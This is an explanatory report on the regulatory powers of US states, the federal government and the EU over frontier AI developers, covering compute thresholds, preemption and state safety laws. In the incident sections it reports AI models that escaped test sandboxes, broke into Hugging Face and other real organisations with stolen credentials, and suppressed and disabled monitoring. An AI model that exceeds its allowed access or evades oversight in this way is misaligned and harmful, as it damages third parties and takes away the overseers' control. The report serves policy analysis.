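# The powers of US states, the US federal government and the European Union over frontier AI

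## Who can regulate frontier AI, and what their powers are measured by

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as the larger members of OpenAI's GPT series or Anthropic's Claude. The US states, the US federal government and the European Union all make law for the companies that build such models. A state can legislate on almost anything that affects its residents, but federal law can displace state law. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) notes that the federal government has no comprehensive AI statute. The EU has one, the AI Act of 2024, but hardly any of the companies that build frontier models are based there.

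### Few companies, and a line drawn in computing power

*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, covers five of the top frontier developers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. Its median estimates of the computing power each used in December 2025 range from the equivalent of 615,000 Nvidia H100 chips at SpaceXAI to 1.74 million at OpenAI. All five are American or have an American parent company. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters in California, which is one reason a single state legislature matters so much to frontier AI regulation. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, so a government with power over the cloud companies has indirect power over the developers.

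American developers' nearest competitors are Chinese firms such as Moonshot AI, Zhipu AI and Alibaba. Prabhakar and colleagues cite assessments from mid-2026 that put the leading Chinese systems about three to eight months behind the strongest closed American ones.

To write a law for these few companies, legislators need a test that separates their models from the thousands of others. Most have chosen the amount of computation used in training. A compute threshold is the number of arithmetic operations in training above which a law applies. California's frontier law of 2025, SB 53, covers general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, or a hundred trillion trillion. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the count includes later fine-tuning and other material modifications as well as the original training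 run. The EU's threshold is a tenth of California's. Under the European Commission's guidelines, which PPC Land (2025) reproduces, a model above 10^25 operations is presumed to be a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", and the Commission can designate others. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train, about twice the EU threshold and a fifth of California's.

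Laws use computation as a measure, rather than something closer to danger, partly because the two seem to go together. Epoch AI points to the link between training compute and scores on standard tests of ability. A compute threshold also singles out wealthy companies. An analysis of SB 53 by the California Legislature quotes the bill's author, who argued that companies at 10^26 operations spend hundreds of millions of dollars on their most advanced models, so the duties fall only on firms that can afford them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that only a few companies can carry out such training runs, and only once or twice a year. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes alternatives, including the number of a model's commercial users. But nobody knows that number until after release, whereas a developer can estimate the computation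 before training starts, which is a large advantage for a law meant to apply early.

One weakness of the measure is that its thresholds stay fixed while more and more models exceed them. According to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), about 30 publicly available models exceeded 10^25 operations in April 2025, and only two exceeded 10^26. The paper's median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models above the lower threshold and 81 above the higher one. A threshold set at one-tenth of the largest training run to date would keep the number steady at around 14 to 16. Article 51 of the AI Act (*AI Act*, ai-act-law.eu) requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that, as of April 2026, the Commission had not committed to doing so, although experts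 and EU governments had urged it to.

The other weakness is that regulators have to trust developers' own figures for computation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all lack an independent technical means of checking how much computation a developer used, or whether it disclosed every training run. Outsiders can only estimate. Epoch AI gives a likely range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 for Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in 2025, and California's threshold is in the middle of that range. A model below the threshold can still be dangerous. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

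### State law, federal law and preemption

American states hold what courts call the police power, a general power to govern that includes protecting public health, safety and welfare. Congress has no such general power and must rely on a specific grant in the Constitution, such as its authority over interstate commerce. A state therefore needs nobody's permission to legislate on AI. Its difficulty is the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law supreme over state law. Preemption is the displacement of state law that follows, and the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023), a primer by the research arm of Congress, sets out the forms it takes:

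- Express preemption occurs when a federal statute or regulation contains words that displace state law. Lawsuits then turn on the wording, and on any "savings clause" that protects certain state laws from displacement.
- Field preemption occurs when federal regulation of a subject is so pervasive, or the federal interest so dominant, that courts infer that Congress left the states no room. The Supreme Court has found this for nuclear safety, the registration of foreign nationals and locomotive equipment.
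- Conflict preemption occurs when a company cannot obey both laws, or when the state law is an obstacle to what Congress set out to achieve.

The Court applies the "cannot obey both" test broadly. It has found compliance impossible even where a company could have asked federal officials for permission to follow the state rule, or could have stopped selling the product. The obstacle test depends on what Congress intended. Stricter state laws remain valid if Congress meant to set a federal floor, a minimum that every company must meet, but not if it meant to set a ceiling.

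Courts sometimes presume that Congress did not intend to displace the states' police powers. The Congressional Research Service describes courts' use of this presumption as inconsistent, and since a 2016 Supreme Court decision the lower courts have disagreed over whether it applies to express preemption. So a state defending an AI law could not count on it. On the other hand, field and conflict preemption both depend on existing federal law, and there is little federal law on frontier AI.

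Federal power also depends on whether the government acts by statute, agency rule or executive order. Congress passes statutes, normally with the president's signature. Federal agencies issue rules under authority that a statute gives them, and rules within that authority bind companies and can preempt state law. An executive order is the president's instruction to the agencies. It can direct them to use powers they already have, but it can't give them new ones.

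President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the order required reports from developers above a compute threshold and from cloud providers that hosted very large clusters. It relied on an existing statute, the Defense Production Act, to require the developers' reports. President Trump was able to revoke the order in January 2025 without a vote in Congress.

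State laws are harder for a president to remove. In December 2025, Trump signed an order against state AI laws that he considered onerous. IA Magazine's *Trump Takes Aim at State Regulation of AI* notes that the order, unlike a statute, does not invalidate those laws or make them easier to challenge. According to ZwillGen's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025), they remain enforceable unless a court or Congress acts.

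### How an EU regulation binds foreign companies

The EU legislates mainly through directives and regulations. A directive requires each member state to pass its own law to achieve a given result. A regulation binds companies directly, in the same words, in all 27 member states, without the need for national laws. The AI Act is a regulation, so a developer faces the same text in France and Poland, whereas in the United States it may face different texts in California and New York.

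The Act's duties apply to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is established. When the duties were about to take effect in 2025, The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) named Google, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Mistral among the developers concerned, of which only Mistral, a French company, is European. The duties also cover Chinese companies, and the Commission sent some of them requests for information in August 2026, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). A developer can avoid the Act by keeping its model off the EU market, but it then gives up its European customers.

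According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the duties on providers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine them followed on 2 August 2026. In the weeks just before the second date, two companies disclosed the most serious incidents so far.

### The incidents of summer 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could exploit software flaws. It had reduced their tendency to refuse such work for the test, and ran them in an environment without direct internet access. The models found a previously unknown flaw in software inside that environment, used it to reach the internet, and then got into Hugging Face's production systems using stolen credentials and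 further flaws. There they took the solutions to the test. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and made it public before OpenAI had identified its own models as the source.

One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol. Another was a more capable research prototype that OpenAI later said it had never intended to release. OpenAI also found that the models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other online services during the incident.

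OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August showing that it had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were exploiting flaws and leaving their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published their own analysis the same day. But OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), so the public must rely mainly on the company's account of the preceding weeks.

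The announcement led Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, disclosed three breaches, the earliest from April. In each case, Anthropic had told a model that it was in a simulation with no internet access and instructed it to break into a fictional target. But the internet connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the test environment.

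The models then attacked real organisations. Claude Opus 4.7 extracted credentials and accessed several hundred rows of a company's data, and it continued after recognising that the system was real. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to extend its attack. An unreleased research model broke into one company's application and stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Neither of the two victims that Anthropic had managed to contact by 30 July had noticed anything.

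Anthropic regards its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of its models' alignment. It stresses that its models used access that had been left open, whereas OpenAI's models had forced their way in. The difference is real, but Anthropic was assessing its own products and was still arranging an outside review when it published.

In both cases, the developers' own tests harmed third parties, and the damage came partly from models that no customer had ever used. This is legally awkward because much product regulation starts to apply when a company puts something on sale. The Commission has asked both companies for information, but Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports that it is disputed whether the AI Act covers such tests.

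### Four questions for every power

The practical worth of a legal power over these developers depends on the answers to four questions.

1. Whom does it reach? SB 53 reaches developers through the size of their models, the AI Act through the European market, and a rule for cloud providers would reach them through their suppliers. Each route leaves somebody out.
2. Does it apply before a model is released? A power that begins with release would not have touched OpenAI's prototype, however dangerous the prototype was to Hugging Face.
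3. What can it order? A duty to publish a safety plan, a fine after the event and an order to stop training are all "regulation", but only an order to stop directly prevents a developer from going ahead.
4. Has it been used? Prabhakar and colleagues deliberately confine their comparison of national policies to what the documents provide, and make no estimate of how well enforcement works. A power that no official has yet exercised may prove weaker in court than on paper, and a developer's lawyers will advise it accordingly.

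## State laws written for frontier developers

Three states have passed laws aimed at frontier developers. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 53 in September 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December, and Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 in July 2026. Only California's law was in force when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and the state concluded that it did not require OpenAI to report the break-in.

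All three laws follow an approach that *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes as trusting companies and then checking on them. Because companies have most of the technical expertise, the laws let them design their own safety practices, require them to disclose what they do, and give public bodies some means of verifying it. The reasoning is that legislators know too little about the risks to write detailed rules, and that disclosure will produce the evidence for better rules later. The disclosure requirements are well developed, but the provisions for verification are much less developed, at least in California and New York.

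### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or who has started training one and intends to use that much, so it can cover a company before it releases a model. The heavier duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose gross revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A small AI laboratory therefore counts as large if its parent company has enough revenue.

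A large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document that explains how it manages catastrophic risk. The California Legislature defined catastrophic risk narrowly. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of these kinds of conduct by the model:

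- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escape from the control of its developer or user.

The framework has to explain how the company decides that a model is dangerous, what precautions it then takes, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects the model's weights, the numerical parameters needed to copy it. It also has to cover the risks of using models inside the company, including the risk that a model evades the company's oversight.

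SB 53 leaves the substance of the framework to the developer. One developer could decide that a model is dangerous at a much lower level of ability than another, and both would comply. Unlike with a voluntary policy, a developer breaks the law if it doesn't follow its own framework. But it can change the framework, and even drop a commitment, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

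A large developer must also publish a report, before or when it releases a model, that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It may redact trade secrets and material that bears on cybersecurity, public safety or national security. No official has to read or approve the report before the model is released, and because the developer can publish it on the day of release, the state may get no advance notice.

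The law also covers models that a company uses only internally. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. This is unusual for a law on commercial products, and it matters after a summer in which an unreleased OpenAI prototype took part in an attack. But the developer only has to summarise assessments it has made, and the summaries are confidential.

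Only the attorney general can sue for violations of SB 53, and the penalty depends on their severity, up to $1 million each. That is at most 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of the smallest company that counts as large. Companies below the revenue line must still publish a shorter report when they release a frontier model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the penalty clause mentions only large developers, so the law sets no fine for smaller companies that violate these duties.

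The attorney general also needs a way to find out about violations. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that enforcement will have to depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's own suspicions. SB 53 bars developers from punishing or silencing a covered employee who tells the attorney general or a federal authority about a substantial danger from catastrophic risk or a violation of the act. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for such warnings and send the employee monthly updates on the developer's response.

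San Francisco Public Press' *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections* reports that the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, accepted amendments in the final weeks that narrowed its whistleblower protections. They cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which leaves out freelancers, board members and most staff. The statute protects reports of any violation of its frontier-developer rules, such as a misleading statement about the company's framework, so the article goes too far in claiming that an employee has to be reporting an actual injury or death or a looming catastrophe. Other employees can still report violations under California's general whistleblower law, which the statute leaves in place.

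### Which incidents a developer must report

A developer has 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The definition covers four events:

1. Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
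2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The Hugging Face break-in caused no known injury and no reported loss close to $1 billion, so only the clause on deception could have covered it. The state's position was that the incident did not meet the reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). KQED, the San Francisco public broadcaster, says this is because the law covers only incidents that injure people or cause catastrophic harm, and expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was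 running.

The state's reading of the statute is defensible, but I doubt it was the only one available. A model's deception of its developer is reportable even if it causes no injury. The exclusion for evaluations applies only to deception, and only where the evaluation was "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI had designed its test to measure how well models exploit software flaws, not whether they deceive OpenAI. But breaking out of a test environment is not obviously deception, and OpenAI could have disputed that the episode demonstrated a materially greater risk of a catastrophe on the statute's scale.

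A later episode comes closer to the definition. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI reported in early October that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The agents were not being tested for deception. Whether the law required a report would depend on whether they used "deceptive techniques" and on how much the episode revealed about catastrophic risk.

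Mission Local, the San Francisco news site that published Pho's article, adds that SB 53 also did not cover the break-ins by Anthropic's models, a similar case at Meta, or an incident in May in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website. KQED points out that nobody in government could tell how often models had escaped control at companies that did not disclose it. A partial answer came in November, when it emerged that OpenAI had told the attorney general's office that it lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The figure is OpenAI's own count of lost control, not a count of confirmed cyberattacks.

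In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, saying the framework should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, 2026).

Any such change has to go through the legislature. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, starting by 1 January 2027, to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but not to the definition of an incident.

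The public can't yet judge how much developers have reported under the existing definition. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to send the legislature its first anonymised summary until January 2027.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature first passed a tougher bill than the law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* says the original bill required developers to adopt safety protocols before releasing a model, submit them to the authorities and review them every year. The attorney general could have sought up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* also lists a third-party review of the safety plan among the bill's main requirements.

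According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed it after legislators agreed to amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The amendments brought the act, including its revenue threshold, close to SB 53. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* gives the new maximum penalties as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and $1,000 a day for failing to file a disclosure.

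New York kept a much shorter deadline than California's, giving developers 72 hours to report an incident. It also created a dedicated oversight office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. According to Government Technology, the office will assess large frontier developers and publish annual reports, while the attorney general can bring civil actions. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the office can also make rules.

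That rulemaking power may be the most important difference between the two laws. SB 53 lets California's Office of Emergency Services make regulations only to accept equivalent federal reporting rules in place of the state's own. If another incident exposes a gap in the law, California needs a new statute, whereas New York's office may be able to fill the gap by rule. Any such rule would have to stay within the powers New York's act grants, and developers would have good reason to test that limit in court.

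Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Annual audits begin on 1 January 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state-level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) finds no equivalent duty in California or New York. The bill summary on LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) mentions rules on the auditor's access and on publishing the results.

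An annual audit answers part of the objection that SB 53 depends on leaks and suspicion, because an outside auditor will examine the company whether or not an employee complains. But the developer hires the auditor, and much of the auditor's job is to check whether the developer followed its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass by following it.

The table compares the main terms. The Illinois entries on reporting come from the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026), and the start dates come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

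| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Recipient of reports | Office of Emergency Services | Office within the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
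| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Every year |

### California's new rules for auditors

An audit is unreliable if the auditor is incompetent or depends on the company's goodwill. On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two bills about AI auditors. CIO Dive reports that AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. SB 813 sets up a system of "independent verification organizations", which assess AI systems and models. California's Government Operations Agency will set the requirements for choosing and regulating them, according to *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*.

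The scheme under SB 813 is voluntary, so a frontier developer can decline to have a verification organisation examine its models. The office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author, describes the scheme as a flexible framework that takes effect on 1 January 2027. A more ambitious earlier version would have created a state commission to write two sets of standards for assessing AI models, one for legal compliance and a higher one for advanced safety, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

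California has begun to regulate auditors but does not require frontier developers to use them, while Illinois will require audits starting in 2028. Developers may well use California's registry to find auditors for the Illinois requirement. If they do, California's standards for independence would affect the quality of Illinois's audits.

### What California gave up with SB 1047

California could have had compulsory audits and several stronger duties two years earlier. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, also by Wiener, which would have imposed duties on developers before they trained and released their largest models. SlashGear's *How California Leads The Way* lists shutoff switches, cybersecurity protections, safeguards against "critical harms" and safety testing before release. Mission Local adds that developers would have had to retain third-party auditors. Pho reports that eight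 of California's members of Congress took the unusual step of intervening over the bill, and Newsom vetoed it.

Governor Gavin Newsom then convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* describes SB 53 as a weaker successor to SB 1047 that attempts to turn those recommendations into law.

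The main thing lost between SB 1047 and SB 53 was a minimum standard of conduct set by the state. SB 1047 would have required a developer to be able to shut its model down, whatever its own safety policy contained. SB 53 requires a developer to describe its precautions and follow that description, so a developer that never promised a shutdown capability does not violate it by lacking one.

Wiener argues that the July break-in showed the veto was a mistake. Newsom's office told Mission Local that he signed SB 53 the year after the veto, and that the law is designed to be updated as threats change. It is hard to know whether SB 1047 would have prevented the attack. OpenAI was running a safety test in what it believed was a contained environment, so it might have met a requirement to test its models and still lost control of them. An outside auditor might have noticed the weaknesses in that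 environment or the warning signs that OpenAI missed, but only if the audit had covered research systems as well as products.

### Cost and duplication

Opponents of these laws object mainly to having several of them. In 2025 Chris Lehane of OpenAI argued against California's approach, saying that state-by-state rules create friction and duplication and that one national standard is better for the country. Meta also lobbied against SB 53, according to SlashGear, while Anthropic endorsed it.

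The three laws partly duplicate one another. From 2027 a developer will have to report incidents to authorities in three states, on two different deadlines, and from 2028 one of those states will also require an audit. But Davis Wright Tremaine's lawyers regard the laws as substantially harmonised, and as a de facto national standard because developers operate in all three states. A company can write one framework for all three and work to the shortest deadline. The burden would grow if other states adopted different definitions or thresholds.

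Several provisions of SB 53 limit duplication. A developer can use the "system card" that companies already issue with new models to meet the duty to publish a release report. The state can accept compliance with an equivalent federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own. Cities and counties may not add their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

SB 53's sponsors respond to complaints about its cost by saying that the companies had already agreed to do most of what it requires. Senator Wiener's office cites voluntary commitments by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models and maintain safety protocols, and presents SB 53 as a way to hold every company to them. Without a law, a developer that dropped its testing to save time would gain on competitors that kept theirs. The sponsors' response is a good one, but it also implies that SB 53 requires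 little of a company that was already keeping its commitments.

Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warns that the summaries on internal use could become a formality, filed every quarter even when nothing has changed, unless the Office of Emergency Services analyses them and shares what it learns. Developers can propose another reasonable schedule, so the filings need not be quarterly. But the larger worry, that the summaries may go unanalysed, is sound, because SB 53 requires the office to review incident reports but not the internal-use summaries, which are the state's main source of information on unreleased models.

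### Penalties, and the power to stop a model

SB 53 gives no official the power to stop a training run or a release. It provides for injunctions only to protect whistleblowers from retaliation. If a company released a model in breach of its own framework, the attorney general could seek a fine under the act, but the model could stay on the market. In Illinois, the remedies Latham & Watkins describes are also civil penalties, which only the attorney general can pursue. New York's known sanctions are financial too, though it is not yet clear how far the new office can go with its rules.

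The risk of a fine can still delay a model's release. A developer whose framework promises certain safeguards has a legal reason to finish them before release, and its lawyers may insist on it. The effect depends on how specific the promise is and whether a $1 million penalty matters to a company that expects to earn far more by releasing early.

The legislators who wrote these laws have also looked outside legislation for a way to slow development. On 4 September 2026, Wiener, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois asked the leading companies to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing" framework with independent verification, as KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports. They presented it as an addition to government action, saying that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could respond.

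California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has taken legal action against OpenAI over the July attack. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) announced a demand for information about cybersecurity incidents at the company. It refers to California's laws in general and does not mention SB 53. Bonta sued on 16 November. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports his allegation that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test dangerous models in a flawed environment.

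The lawsuit makes two claims, unfair competition and public nuisance, both under general California law. It seeks a penalty of $2,500 for each violation, according to International Business Times UK, which is a small fraction of SB 53's maximum. But Bonta is also asking for injunctions, which could require OpenAI to change how it develops and tests its models, something a penalty under SB 53 could not do. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found. No court has ruled on the claims yet.

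## State powers that do not depend on AI laws

Bonta could sue OpenAI without relying on an AI statute because states have general powers over companies. They supervise charities, punish unfair business practices, and decide who may build on their land and connect to their electricity grids. Legislators created these powers long before frontier models existed, so which developers they reach is partly an accident. Charity law reaches only one developer, OpenAI, but it protects a body there with the authority to halt a model's release, which SB 53 does not provide for.

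### OpenAI's restructuring and the law of charities

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, benefits all of humanity. A charity has no shareholders to sue directors who neglect its purpose, so states give their attorneys general much of the job of enforcing it. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, in OpenAI's case everybody. California's attorney general supervises charitable assets under a state law that also covers nonprofits incorporated elsewhere if they do business or hold assets in California.

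OpenAI's first restructuring plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the commercial business. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened a review in October 2024 and coordinated it with Bonta. Under pressure from both, OpenAI changed the plan. The business would become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter, and the nonprofit would still control it. In October 2025 the two attorneys general agreed not to object, in return for a list of commitments. The most important ones for frontier models are these:

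- The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee, a group of board members who review how OpenAI develops and releases models, belongs to the nonprofit. Its chair, Zico Kolter, does not sit on the company's board but can attend all its meetings.
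- The committee can require precautions "up to and including halting the release of models", even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit release.

The last commitment goes further than anything in SB 53. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, reports that OpenAI published a new framework in May 2026 to comply with SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. The new framework omits a promise in OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework to stop developing a model further once it reaches "critical" capabilities. The committee can halt a release even if both frameworks permit it.

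The committee's authority over training is less clear. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which records the agreement with OpenAI, mentions only releases in its clause on halting. But it puts model development under the committee's oversight and requires a separate contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. That contract might allow the committee to stop a training run, but OpenAI has not published it or explained which decisions count as matters of safety and security.

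All of this authority belongs to the committee, and Bonta cannot use the agreement to order a halt himself. The agreement mostly gives him information and a court in which to enforce its terms. Senior managers must be available to meet his office every quarter, and members of one of the nonprofit's board committees must be available twice a year. The nonprofit must give him 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change of mission or a move of either headquarters out of California, and he can hire experts to review the plan at the nonprofit's expense. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

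The agreement sets no penalty for a breach. If OpenAI stripped the committee of its authority, a judge could plausibly order the company to restore it. It would be much harder to persuade a judge that the committee had approved a model it should have stopped, because the agreement specifies who decides but includes little about how to decide well. The nonprofit's control also depends on a special class of shares, which its board may decide to give up. Bonta would get advance notice of any change to the company's charter that weakened those shares, but the agreement gives him no veto. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI reportedly plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner, and calls on the company to confirm that the nonprofit's powers will survive.

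### Whether anyone used the conditions in 2026

Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed. He said its requests for more information had delayed other models too, and that nobody had pushed back. This testimony is better evidence of restraint than anything a state has obtained under its frontier law, but the public doesn't know which models were delayed, when or why. The attorneys general may deserve credit for preserving a working safeguard, though the committee already had this authority before the agreement.

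There is no public evidence that the committee knew about the earlier escapes from OpenAI's test environments before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI said afterwards that the committee was overseeing the company's review of the incident, according to Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*. The committee is made up of part-time board members, and Not For Private Gain found no sign that it has its own staff. It would struggle to supervise a research operation in which hundreds of agents can act over a weekend, unless employees told it about problems.

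Its independence is also limited because most of the nonprofit's directors sit on the company's board too. The agreement required a second director, besides Kolter, who would serve only the nonprofit. OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety, on 9 September 2026. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment of the agreement's first year, his appointment came about six weeks before the deadline and brought the number of such directors to two out of 11.

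As far as is publicly known, neither attorney general went to court over the conditions in 2026. Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the duty to put the mission first on safety, citing the Hugging Face attack among other incidents. But the attack is weak evidence of a breach, because directors who cared only about the mission could still have overseen a badly secured test. Bonta would need internal records to show that they had weighed profits against safety. His November lawsuit names both the nonprofit and the company as defendants, but neither of its claims is for breach of the 2025 agreement.

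Charity law also has some effect on consumer products, because a halted release keeps a model from customers and OpenAI promised Bonta that it would continue to reduce risks to teenagers. The law can affect how OpenAI buys computing power too. ArcaMax reports that a coalition called EyesOnOpenAI asked Bonta to treat several OpenAI leaders' shares in Cerebras, a chip company that does business with OpenAI, as evidence of self-dealing under California's nonprofit law. But no charity controls Anthropic, Google, Meta or SpaceXAI, so an attorney general has no comparable way to supervise them.

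### Consumer protection: from a letter to a lawsuit

Every state has a law against unfair or deceptive business practices, and its attorney general can normally investigate and sue under it. In early August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, 15 attorneys general led by Brenna Bird of Iowa told OpenAI to preserve all its records of the intrusion and warned that it might have violated state and federal law (MLex, *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials*, 2026). A letter like this is not a court order, but a judge is likely to penalize a company that destroys evidence after receiving one.

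The next step is a subpoena, which legally requires a company to answer. Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, announced one on 21 August in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Bonta served his subpoena at the end of September.

OpenAI's answers did not satisfy Bonta. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company gave him public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of every incident it knew about. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. If Bonta's account is right, a developer can delay a state investigation for some time by handing over little. Through the lawsuit, he can also ask the judge to order OpenAI to produce the records.

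His unfair-competition claim rests partly on what OpenAI told the public. The complaint alleges that OpenAI gave assurances of strict control and constant oversight during its experiments while missing or ignoring signs that agents had escaped. A developer that had made no specific promises about its test environments would be harder to accuse of deception, so the suit could give companies a reason to say less about safety.

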